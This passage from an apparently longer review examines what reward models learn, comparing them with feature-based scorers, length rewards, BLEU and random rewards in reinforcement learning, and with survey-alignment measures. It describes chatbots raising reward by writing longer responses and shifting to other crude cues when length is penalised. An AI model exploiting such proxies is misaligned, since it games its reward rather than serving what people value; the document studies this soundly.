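The reward models in the two studies are about equally accurate, at 71% and 72%, despite a large difference in size. The feature-based models, however, are 15 points apart. That gap must come mainly from the features or from which pairs each study used.

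GPT-4 read the whole conversation before rating the responses, but the autoencoder worked from embeddings of the responses alone. Whether a response is relevant or correct depends on the question, and Movva and colleagues suggest that this missing context accounts for part of the gap on HH-RLHF. Their own tests support this. A classifier that used the full response embeddings reached an AUC of only 0.647, so most of the loss had happened before the autoencoder reduced them to 32 features. Adding terms for how the prompt and response interact raised the AUC to 0.674, though the same change made little difference on average across datasets.

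The studies also used different parts of the data. Sharma and colleagues used only the helpfulness pairs, whereas Movva and colleagues' features include several about harmful requests. In Movva and colleagues' results for HH-RLHF, people disliked responses that deflected a question, but also ones that went along with violent or illegal requests. Whether people want a direct answer therefore depends on the request. A single weight on directness can't capture this, just as a single weight on rudeness can't suit both comedy and medical advice.

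Sharma and colleagues used features that someone expected to matter, and GPT-4 rated every pair on all of them. The autoencoder described each pair with about four features, selected because they were common. This makes its features the cruder baseline, and so the more informative one. They do well on LMArena, where formatting and refusals have large effects, but badly on HH-RLHF, where the reward model has learned something they don't capture.

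### A feature whose sign changes

Building a sign-correct baseline requires knowing whether people like or dislike each feature, and Movva and colleagues found that this can depend on the dataset. On HH-RLHF, responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing them had a win rate 14 percentage points lower. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. Both figures control for length.

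In the LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, the researchers found responses that correctly refused toxic requests, often paired with unsafe responses that users preferred. A dislike of overcautious chatbots therefore doesn't fully explain the LMArena result.

Refusals are not the only feature whose effect varies by dataset. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on HH-RLHF. Reddit users like a critical stance that stresses harms, but people on Community Alignment dislike it. By contrast, direct answers and structured formatting predicted preference across the datasets.

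An equal-weight rule built for HH-RLHF would therefore have some wrong signs on LMArena, and giving a feature's weight the wrong sign does much more damage than giving it the wrong size. The correct sign depends on the raters and the mix of questions. Reward models have the same problem. Developers often train them on several datasets, and the conflicting preferences may cancel out or produce something unexpected.

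Movva and colleagues measured how much the sign of the refusal feature affects a reward model's safety score. They trained a model on LMArena and tested it on the safety part of *RewardBench 2*, where it scored 8.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. They then swapped the labels on the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal became the preferred response. After 1,000 swaps, a newly trained model scored 46.2%, and its results on the other parts of the benchmark did not measurably change. The original model had learned what LMArena users choose, which is the first of the three things that "learned human values" can mean. Its safety score shows that this can differ greatly from what a developer wants a chatbot to value.

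### Using features to pick responses

A reward model's real job is to help produce better responses, and predicting choices is only a proxy for that. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) tested features for this purpose in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*. They had a language model rate each response from 1 to 10 on 13 qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and level of detail. They added the response's length as a fourteenth feature and fitted the 14 weights by logistic regression on human choices. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' features, which only compare two responses, these score each response separately, so their weighted sum can replace a reward model directly.

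The main comparison is unusually fair in one respect, because both scorers used the same human choices and the same language model, Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. One used it to rate the 13 qualities. The other was a standard reward model, made by training Flan-T5-XL to output a single score. Each picked the best of 16 responses from a smaller model. Claude 2 judged whether the pick was better than a response drawn at random from the same 16, so a scorer that had learned nothing would win 50% of the time.

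| Scorer | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 features, rated by Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard reward model on Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| 14 features, rated by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Reward model trained on much more data | 82.9% | 61.9% |

SHP is a collection of Reddit comments. The standard errors are 3 to 6 points, except for the GPT-3.5 results, which come from a single run and have none.

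On HH-RLHF, the features beat the standard reward model by 15 points, which is more than three standard errors. On SHP, the lead is less than 2 points and could easily be chance. The large lead on HH-RLHF is better evidence about reward models trained on small datasets than about reward models in general. Go and colleagues drew only 20,000 pairs from each dataset and suggest that this may have been too few for the standard reward model. The reward model in the last row, which other developers had trained on a larger collection that includes HH-RLHF, did at least as well as the features on HH-RLHF.

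The judge may have favoured the features too. Go and colleagues asked Claude 2 to rate the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of each response, and they had built features for all four. A scorer that adds up AI ratings of these qualities has an advantage when another AI uses the same qualities to pick the winner. They list the lack of human judges as a limitation.

Another of their experiments suggests that features also hold up better under stronger selection. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, they trained each kind of scorer to imitate a "gold" reward model, then used it to pick the best response from increasingly large batches. They calculated the rank correlation between the scorer's and the gold model's average scores as the batches grew, where 1 means that the two always rose together. On SHP, the correlation was 0.93 for the features rated by Flan-T5 but 0.06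 for the standard reward model, even though the two had nearly tied on win rate. On HH-RLHF, the figures were 0.93 and 0.67.

### What reward models miss, and what they inherit

Adding simple features to a reward model would not help if the model had already learned everything they measure. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added four features to ten language models that they trained on HH-RLHF: the response's length, whether it is a refusal, its toxicity, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. Pairwise accuracy rose by 7 to 11 percentage points for every model, and the best model went from 72% to 83%.

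For that model, they also tried the features one at a time:

| Input | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 74% |
| Text and length | 75% |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 78% |
| Text and all four | 83% |

Toxicity and similarity, the two features that need another trained model to compute, help most. Part of the gain may therefore come from new knowledge those models add. That explanation doesn't apply to length, which the reward model could in principle have computed from the text.

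These gains are surprisingly large. The best model has about 435 million parameters, yet with four extra numbers it scores 11 points above the 72% of Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model. The gain from length is especially hard to explain, because preferred responses in HH-RLHF average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Until someone repeats the result, it is better evidence that reward models miss some simple features than of how much accuracy they lose as a result. The experiment also adds the features to the text, so it doesn't show how well they would predict preferences on their own.

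Reward models can miss simple patterns in the preference data. They also inherit leanings from the language models they were built on, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found. So when a reward model beats a list of features, some of its lead in predicting people's choices may come from what the base model absorbed from its original training text, rather than from those choices. Two reward models with the same accuracy may still favour different values in cases the test doesn't cover.

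Named features still have this problem if an AI model rates them. Go and colleagues fitted weights to the human choices in HH-RLHF twice, once with GPT-3.5's ratings and once with Flan-T5's. Readability got a weight of +0.18 in the first fit and −0.12 in the second. Helpfulness had the largest weight in the first and the ninth largest in the second. The human choices came from the same dataset, so the two models must have used the words in different senses or made different mistakes. But because the features are named, anyone who reads the list of weights can see the discrepancy.

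### Are fitted weights needed?

All the feature-based models so far learned their weights from human choices. Dawes's results raise the question of whether they needed to. With Sharma and colleagues' features, an equal-weight rule would count the good features on which one response wins and subtract the number on which it loses. Sharma and colleagues do not report a result for such a rule, so it can't be compared with their 71.3%.

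There is reason to expect it to come close. In the earlier worked example with noisy choices, equal weights with the right signs lost at most about two points, as long as the features were not negatively correlated. A gap of that size would be hard to detect with 1,000 pairs. The signs might be a bigger problem than the weights. It is easy to guess that people prefer relevant and truthful responses, but harder to guess the sign for authoritativeness or for rare words.

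Go and colleagues' features allow a more specific estimate, because they published all 14 weights for HH-RLHF. They had worded each rating scale so that 10 was the good end. For bias, for example, 10 means "not biased at all". An equal-weight rule would therefore just add up the standardised ratings and the length. The formulas from the previous section then give the correlation between this sum and the fitted score:

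| Who rated the features | If the features are uncorrelated | If every pair of features correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.57 | 0.94 |

The answer depends heavily on how the features correlate. Go and colleagues found that most of the correlations were positive, because some of the features measure similar things. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but if it is about right, the equal-weight sum and the fitted score would rank around 90% of pairs the same way. The positive correlations are also some evidence that the qualities people want from a chatbot mostly don't conflict. Completeness and brevity may, but a response that an AI rates highly on one quality tends to get high ratings on the others.

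The overlap also explains some odd weights. Relevance has a slightly negative weight with Flan-T5's ratings, although people surely don't dislike relevant responses. When several features carry nearly the same information, regression can shift weight from one to another without changing its predictions much, and some weights end up with the wrong sign.

The clearest sign that the weights matter little is that one feature alone did about as well as all 14. Go and colleagues repeated the best-of-16 test on HH-RLHF using only Flan-T5's rating of overall helpfulness, which needs no fitted weights. It won 70.7% of the time, compared with 74.2% for all 14 features and 75.4% for a set of six: helpfulness, attention to context, level of detail, factual accuracy, length and lack of bias. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so these results are indistinguishable. All three are well above the standard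 reward model's 58.8%, and asking Flan-T5 the helpfulness question alone gave about three quarters of the features' lead over that model.

Unequal weights beat equal weights in the one direct comparison. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that rate responses on ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding toxic language, and combine the ratings into one score. They note that some developers weight the rules equally, some pick rules at random, and some search for the weights that do best on the benchmark itself, which risks leaking the test data into the model.

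Li and colleagues' own method weights each rule by its entropy, a measure of how evenly the rule's ratings are spread over the scale. If a rule gives the rating z with probability p(z), its entropy is H = −Σ p(z) log p(z). This is 0 if the rule always gives the same rating and highest if it gives every rating equally often. They had a large language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and another safety dataset. Rules with higher entropy tended to be less accurate, meaning that they gave the preferred response the higher rating less often. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on the other dataset, though with only ten rules in each case. They therefore made each rule's weight proportional to e^(−H/2).

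They also offer a theorem that training would give a weight close to zero to a rule with the highest possible entropy. But the theorem assumes that such a rule doesn't rate preferred responses higher than rejected ones, which high entropy doesn't imply. A rule could use every rating equally often and still always give the preferred response the higher rating. The support for the method is therefore the observed correlation and the method's results.

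Li and colleagues report that these weights beat both equal and random weights on the safety tasks of *RewardBench*, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*. That counts against the idea that any positive weights will do, but it doesn't show that a fitted model beats equal weights. The formula for these weights uses only the spread of the ratings, not the human choices, so it is itself a sign-correct baseline by the definition used here.

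The equal-weight baseline that it beat may also have been weak. The equal-weight rule standardises the features first, but Li and colleagues describe a weighted sum of scores between 0 and 1, without that step. In an unstandardised sum, rules whose ratings vary more have more influence, and these tend to be the high-entropy rules, which were the least accurate. Giving them less weight partly corrects for this, and standardising might have achieved some of the same improvement.

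The weights can't differ much. If the ratings have ten levels, their entropy is at most log 10, so no rule can have more than √10, or about 3.2, times the weight of another. If the rules are also uncorrelated and standardised, the weighted score would have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the equal-weight sum.

On this benchmark, Li and colleagues' method, which uses ten sensible rules with unfitted weights, also beat reward models trained on preference pairs in the usual way. The benchmark suits the rules, since many of its tasks test whether a refusal scores higher than a dangerous or offensive answer. The same rules would probably predict people's choices much less well on LMArena, where users often prefer the unsafe answer.

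## Training on length, word overlap or random numbers instead of a learned reward

Most of the comparisons so far tested which scorer better predicts people's choices. Researchers have also trained chatbots with a crude scorer instead of a reward model and compared them with chatbots trained in the usual way. If the chatbots are equally good, whatever the reward model learned beyond the crude scorer made no visible difference.

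### A reward for length

The best-known experiment of this kind dates from 2023 and used models that are weak by current standards. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, started from versions of Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta, that had already learned to imitate good answers. They trained these models further in three settings:

- **WebGPT.** The model writes long answers to general questions. People supplied the preference labels.
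- **Stack.** The model answers technical questions from the website Stack Exchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.
- **RLCD.** The model acts as an assistant in a conversation. A language model wrote both responses in each pair, following different instructions, such as an added request to be unhelpful for the response that counts as worse.

In each setting, they trained a reward model on the preference pairs. They then trained one chatbot on the reward model's scores and another on this formula:

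reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Length is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The target length, L, is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A response of exactly the target length gets a reward of 1, and one half as long gets 0.5. The reward depends only on length, not on whether the response answers the question.

Simulated judges then compared each chatbot's responses with the starting model's on 500 prompts per setting. The table gives the win rates, with the average response length in brackets. The starting model's responses averaged 100, 203 and 59 tokens.

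| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Trained on length | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Trained on length, no penalty for drifting | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the top two rows are indistinguishable in all three settings.

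This tie is surprising because the reward models were clearly better than length at predicting preferences. Always choosing the longer response was right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, while the reward models were right 61.5%, 70% and 80% of the time. Choosing by length improved on chance by only 44% to 50% as much as the reward models did.

Part of the explanation is that the test pairs could differ in many ways, while during reinforcement learning the reward model scores responses that all come from one chatbot. The easiest way for that chatbot to raise its reward was to write more. Singhal and colleagues drew sets of eight responses to the same prompt and found that length and reward had an average correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. At 0.72, length accounts for about half of the variation in reward.

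They also estimated how much of the increase in reward had nothing to do with length. They grouped responses by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so 2% of the gain was unrelated to length. The figure was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the responses were already close to the maximum length.

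The 2% figure is rough because training more than doubled the length of the WebGPT responses, so few responses from before and after training fell in the same length group. In a second run that kept the chatbot closer to its starting point, 15% of the gain was unrelated to length, though the total gain was much smaller.

### What else the length reward relied on

On Stack, picking the longest of eight responses worked at least as well as training on length, as we would expect if the judges wanted only longer responses. But on WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight won only about half the time, even though they were longer than the responses of the chatbot trained on length. Unlike training, picking cannot change what the starting model writes, and the longest of its eight responses may be long because it rambles or repeats itself.

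The direction of that change depends partly on a second term in the training objective. The chatbot does not maximise the reward alone. It maximises

reward − λ × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A chatbot could reach its target length by repeating one sentence, but the starting model would rarely do this, so the penalty would be large. Adding relevant detail costs less. Singhal and colleagues suggest that this is how a reward for length can teach a model to write more descriptive answers.

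The results without the penalty fit this explanation. The win rate fell from 64% to 51% on RLCD. It also fell on WebGPT, though that drop could be due to chance. A problem with the training could also explain the drop on RLCD, where responses without the penalty averaged 163 tokens, far above the target of 120.

The length reward worked partly because the starting model had already learned from a great deal of human writing what an ordinary answer looks like, and the penalty kept the chatbot close to that model. The equal-weight rules in Dawes's studies similarly relied on features that experts had chosen.

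Twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, rather than people, judged these responses, and such judges may favour long ones. That bias would raise the scores of both trained chatbots against the starting model. It can't explain why the chatbot trained on length beat the longest of eight responses, since those were longer. On WebGPT, it would also make the learned reward look better than it was, because the chatbot trained on that reward wrote almost twice as much as the one trained on length.

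Reward models could learn more than length from some datasets. Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs until longer responses were no more likely to be preferred than shorter ones, then trained new reward models on the rest. On Stack, accuracy fell to 61.9%, but the chatbot trained with the new reward model wrote shorter responses than the starting model and won 57% of comparisons with the standard chatbot. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%, which suggests that the original reward model had learned little except length. On RLCD, the new model's reward still had a correlation of 0.62 with length.

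### Length in newer reward models

Developers now curate preference data to weaken the link between length and reward, and it has weakened. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write five responses to each of 5,000 prompts and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, which led a public ranking of reward models. The correlation between length and score was 0.31. The longest response got the highest score for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The top-scoring responses were on average 7.5% longer than the bottom-scoring ones.

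A correlation of 0.31 means that length accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores, compared with half on WebGPT. The two figures are calculated slightly differently, because Yin and colleagues pooled all the prompts while Singhal and colleagues worked within each prompt. But for the longest response to win 30.8% of the time, the correlation within each prompt would also have to be about 0.3. Both numbers come from a reward model's scores for one chatbot's answers and don't measure how much people care about length.

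A reward model can be biased toward length even when its scores correlate only weakly with length overall. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they had a language model write a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was almost three times as long. A reward model whose scores depended only on correctness would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, padded or not.

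None of the five did. An older model performed at chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one, so it was mostly choosing the longer text. Several newer models favored shorter answers, so padding a correct answer made them more likely to prefer the wrong one. Fein and colleagues think the effort to remove the preference for long answers went too far. The sign of the length feature therefore depends on the reward model, much as the sign of the refusal feature depended on the dataset.

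Penalising length during training can also introduce other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a Skywork reward model and subtracted a fixed amount for every 100 tokens. The responses became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes. When one crude cue is removed from a reward, the chatbot may respond to another crude cue rather than to what people value.

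These studies examined reward models or penalised length. None trained a chatbot on length alone, so they don't show whether a length reward would still do as well as a current reward model, though the weaker correlations make that less likely.

### Word overlap with a reference answer

A more recent rival scores a response by comparing its words with those of a good answer. BLEU, a measure that researchers devised in 2002 for machine translation, counts how many of the response's word sequences also occur in a reference text:

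BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the response that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. A cap prevents a response from earning extra credit by repeating a matching phrase. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the response is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the response.

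Suppose a response has 80 words, the reference has 100, and the four shares are 60%, 40%, 30% and 20%. The fourth root of their product is 0.35, the brevity penalty is 0.78, and BLEU is 0.27. BLEU gives no credit for synonyms, so a response that makes all the same points in different words scores very low. Researchers have long considered it unsuitable for open-ended writing.

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested BLEU on 889 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). The dataset contains no reference answers, so they used other language models to generate some.

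| Scorer | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 60.9% |
| Always prefer the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points. In their introduction, Chang and colleagues also give a lower figure for the largest reward model, 75.6%, which would narrow the gap further. BLEU with five references achieves 73% of the gain from the length rule to the 27-billion-parameter model, or 87% with the lower figure.

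They then used BLEU as a reward. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, they chose the 5,000 on which the model's responses had the lowest BLEU scores. They trained three small open models on these prompts in three ways: imitating the reference answers, reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward, and reinforcement learning with the 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

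| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation of the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training on BLEU produced 89% of the learned reward's improvement on the larger Qwen model and 61% on the smaller one. On Llama, it did slightly better than the learned reward, but simple imitation beat both. The prompts were chosen by their BLEU scores, which could have favoured BLEU, but the learned reward did about equally well when the reward model was used to select hard prompts instead.

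Two annotators also compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each reading 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written which. One judged the response from BLEU training to be at least as good in 67.5% of the pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so they are weaker evidence of equality than they seem. If 20% of the pairs were ties, for example, 52.5% would mean that the response from BLEU training was better in 32.5% of the pairs and worse in 47.5%. Both annotators were co-authors, though they had not helped to set up the task, and they agreed only moderately. The result makes it unlikely that the model trained on BLEU had learned to match words at the expense of sense, but it can't rule out a modest advantage for the learned reward.

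### Where the information comes from

BLEU is a crude measure, but a reference answer written by a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet already contains the facts, format and level of detail of a good answer. BLEU only measures how close a response is to that reference. When a tiny model wrote the references instead, BLEU's agreement with people fell by more than 11 points, to below that of the length rule. This is strong evidence that much of the information comes from the references. The near-tie with 23 named features had a similar explanation, since GPT-4 had done the difficult work of rating them.

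The reference answers only partly explain the training results. Training the models to imitate the same answers worked less well than training on BLEU for both Qwen models, so scoring the model's own attempts must have helped. The references for those runs came from an existing dataset. People had written 45% of the answers in the larger pool, and language models such as ChatGPT had written most of the rest.

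BLEU's near-tie therefore shows that, for ordinary requests, good examples can replace much of what developers usually get from preference labels, not that the reward model failed to learn what people want. BLEU can't score a response to a new prompt until somebody has written a good answer to it, which a reward model doesn't need. BLEU's scores also matched people's judgments least on mathematics and reasoning, probably because there are many ways to write the same correct solution.

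When Chang and colleagues standardised and averaged BLEU and reward-model scores, the combined score matched people's judgements more often than either did alone, so each scorer must correct some of the other's mistakes.

Better agreement with people did not reliably produce better chatbots. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on references from several models and compared the results with how well each model's references had agreed with human choices. The correlation was 0.34, which they call moderately strong, but with so few models it could easily be chance.

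### Rewards that contain no information

The most extreme substitute is a random reward, which, unlike length or BLEU, measures nothing about the response. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learn to solve mathematics problems. The usual reward for this is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, with no reward model involved. The researchers replaced it with increasingly useless alternatives and tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before this training.

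| A response gets a reward of 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer is the one the model gave most often in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced 74% of the improvement that correct rewards did. Reward probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0.1% gave similar results, although the speed of learning varied.

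The effect depended heavily on the model. Other Qwen2.5 models also gained from some of the useless rewards, but Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed the same or got worse. OLMo2 improved substantially only when the reward depended on the correct answer. Another study, *Mirage or Method?* (2025), found that useless rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task but not on the others tested.

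Shao and colleagues found that one behavior training brought out in Qwen was writing code to solve math problems. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, though the model couldn't run it and had to write out the supposed results itself. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training on random rewards, up to 95.6% of answers contained code. Across the different rewards, an average of 58% of the total gain came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

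The researchers tested this explanation by making models use code without any extra training. When they forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Unlike the Llama model, the Qwen model already had a useful habit of solving problems with code, though it did not always do so.

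### How a coin toss can change a model

It is still odd that random rewards strengthen any habit. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), draws several responses to each problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It then makes the tokens in above-average responses more likely and those in below-average responses less likely. When a coin toss sets each reward, every response is equally likely to be above or below average, so the two effects should cancel out.

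Shao and colleagues argue that they do not, because of a safety feature in GRPO called clipping. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set proportion from its earlier value, often 20%, clipping blocks further pushes in the same direction but still allows pushes back. For a token that had a probability of 2%, only downward pushes count once random pushes have raised it above 2.4%, and only upward pushes count once they have lowered it below 1.6%, so the two limits are roughly balanced.

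A token that had a probability of 90% would have an upper limit of 108%, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit ever applies. Clipping therefore counteracts falls in the token's probability but not rises. So, on average, random rewards favour whatever the model was already very likely to write. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the increase in code and the gain in accuracy both disappeared, although individual runs could still drift up or down by chance.

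A competing explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems. Random rewards might therefore have helped it recall answers from its original training data.

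To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Wu and colleagues also found that some of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the format of the prompt. The untrained model did badly when given problems in a chat template, and much of the improvement from training only restored the score it could reach without the template.

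The arithmetic problems are uncontaminated, but they differ in kind from those in MATH-500. Evaluating a long expression leaves little choice of method, so there may be no rarely used method for random rewards to strengthen. AIME 2025, a set of competition problems written after the models' training data ended, is a closer comparison. Correct rewards were clearly better on it, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This supports the view that memorisation inflated the MATH-500 results, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each one accounts for 3.3 points.

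Memorisation is probably not the full explanation either. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help even when the tests are not contaminated. They find that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that this alone does not improve them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, leaves the question open. It lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations, and notes that the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

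*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The rewards contained no information about correctness in either case, so the difference came from the instruction and how the model already responded to it.

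Which explanation is right matters little for the question of human values. The experiments used mathematics problems with a single correct answer, and did not use a reward model or human preferences. They show that improvement after training does not prove that the content of the reward mattered. A developer who trains a chatbot on a reward model and sees it improve needs a control run with random rewards before crediting the reward model.

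Chang and colleagues trained chatbots on random rewards as a control. On their four benchmarks, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 34.3 to 35.3, while the learned reward raised it to 45.9. Random rewards lowered Qwen2.5-3B's average from 30.1 to 25.8. The content of the reward therefore mattered in those runs, whether it came from a reward model or from word overlap. Singhal and colleagues did not include a random reward, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the length reward's improvement was due to length.

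## Agreement with public opinion against uniformly random answers

Researchers also commonly look for evidence of a language model's values by giving it an opinion survey and comparing its answers with those of different social groups. If its answers are closest to those of liberals, for example, they may conclude that the model reflects liberal opinions. A control for this comparison can be a uniform respondent, a crude baseline that ignores the question and picks every option equally often.

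### Reading opinions from answer probabilities

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 demographic groups. The 1,498 multiple-choice questions came from polls that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021.

The researchers give the model a question with options labelled A, B, C and so on. They read off the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token, leave out the option of refusing to answer, and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. They then compare this distribution with the percentages of people in a group who chose each option.

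Most of the options have an order. "A great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all", so the researchers use the Wasserstein distance, which counts how far answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by two steps costs 0.2. For a question with N options,

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The final score is the average over all questions. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they are at opposite ends of the scale.

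All 60 groups resembled the general public more than any model did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Base models, which have learned only from internet text, came closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. All the models had low scores for people over 65 and widowed people. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually raised its score for that group, but only modestly.

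The differences between groups were small. Ada, a base model from OpenAI, scored 0.833 with people earning less than $30,000 and 0.807 with people earning over $100,000, so a slight bias in the method could change which group scores highest. Ada was the smallest of the nine models, yet it scored higher than the others with nearly every group. This suggests that a high score may come from something other than knowledge of people's opinions.

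### Correcting for the order of the answers

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) applied the same method to 43 models, using 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey that asks about facts such as sex, education and income.

All the models, especially the small ones, tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers replaced the label B with I, small models favoured I instead. A and I are both common first words in English sentences, which probably explains the preference.

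To correct for such biases, the researchers asked each question with the answers in every possible order, up to 5,000 orders for long questions and 50 for OpenAI's models, and averaged the probability that each answer received. After this correction, a model that always picks A has uniform answers, because each answer is labelled A equally often. A uniform result therefore means that the content of the answers made no difference, though the model may have strongly favoured one option each time.

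The corrected answers of base models were almost exactly uniform on every question, whatever the model's size. People's answers split about evenly on sex, but most people say no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Models trained to follow instructions gave less uniform answers, but these were not consistently closer to the census. All the models' answers were closer to uniform than to those of the population of the United States or of any state. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

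That comparison is somewhat harsh on the models because it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises giving weight to answers that few people choose. Suppose 95% of people answer "no" and a model gives "no" a probability of 75%. The model is 20 points away from the people and 25 points away from an even split, but its divergence is 0.23 from the people and 0.13 from the even split. The choice of measure can't fully explain the result, however. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the test on the Pew questions with Santurkar and colleagues' measure, leaving out OpenAI's models because of the cost. Every model tested was still closer to uniformly random answers than to any group.

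### How a group can look closest by default

If a model's answers are nearly uniform, the group that looks closest to it will be the one whose own answers are nearest to uniform. Take one question with four options, two groups, and a model that leans towards agreeing:

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Group Y | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
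| Uniform respondent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Model | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% |

To get the Wasserstein distance, add up the percentages from left to right and compare the running totals. For the uniform respondent these are 25, 50 and 75, and for Group Y they are 60, 85 and 95. The gaps are 35, 35 and 20 points, so the distance is 0.90 and the alignment is 1 − 0.90/3, or 0.70. The other scores follow in the same way:

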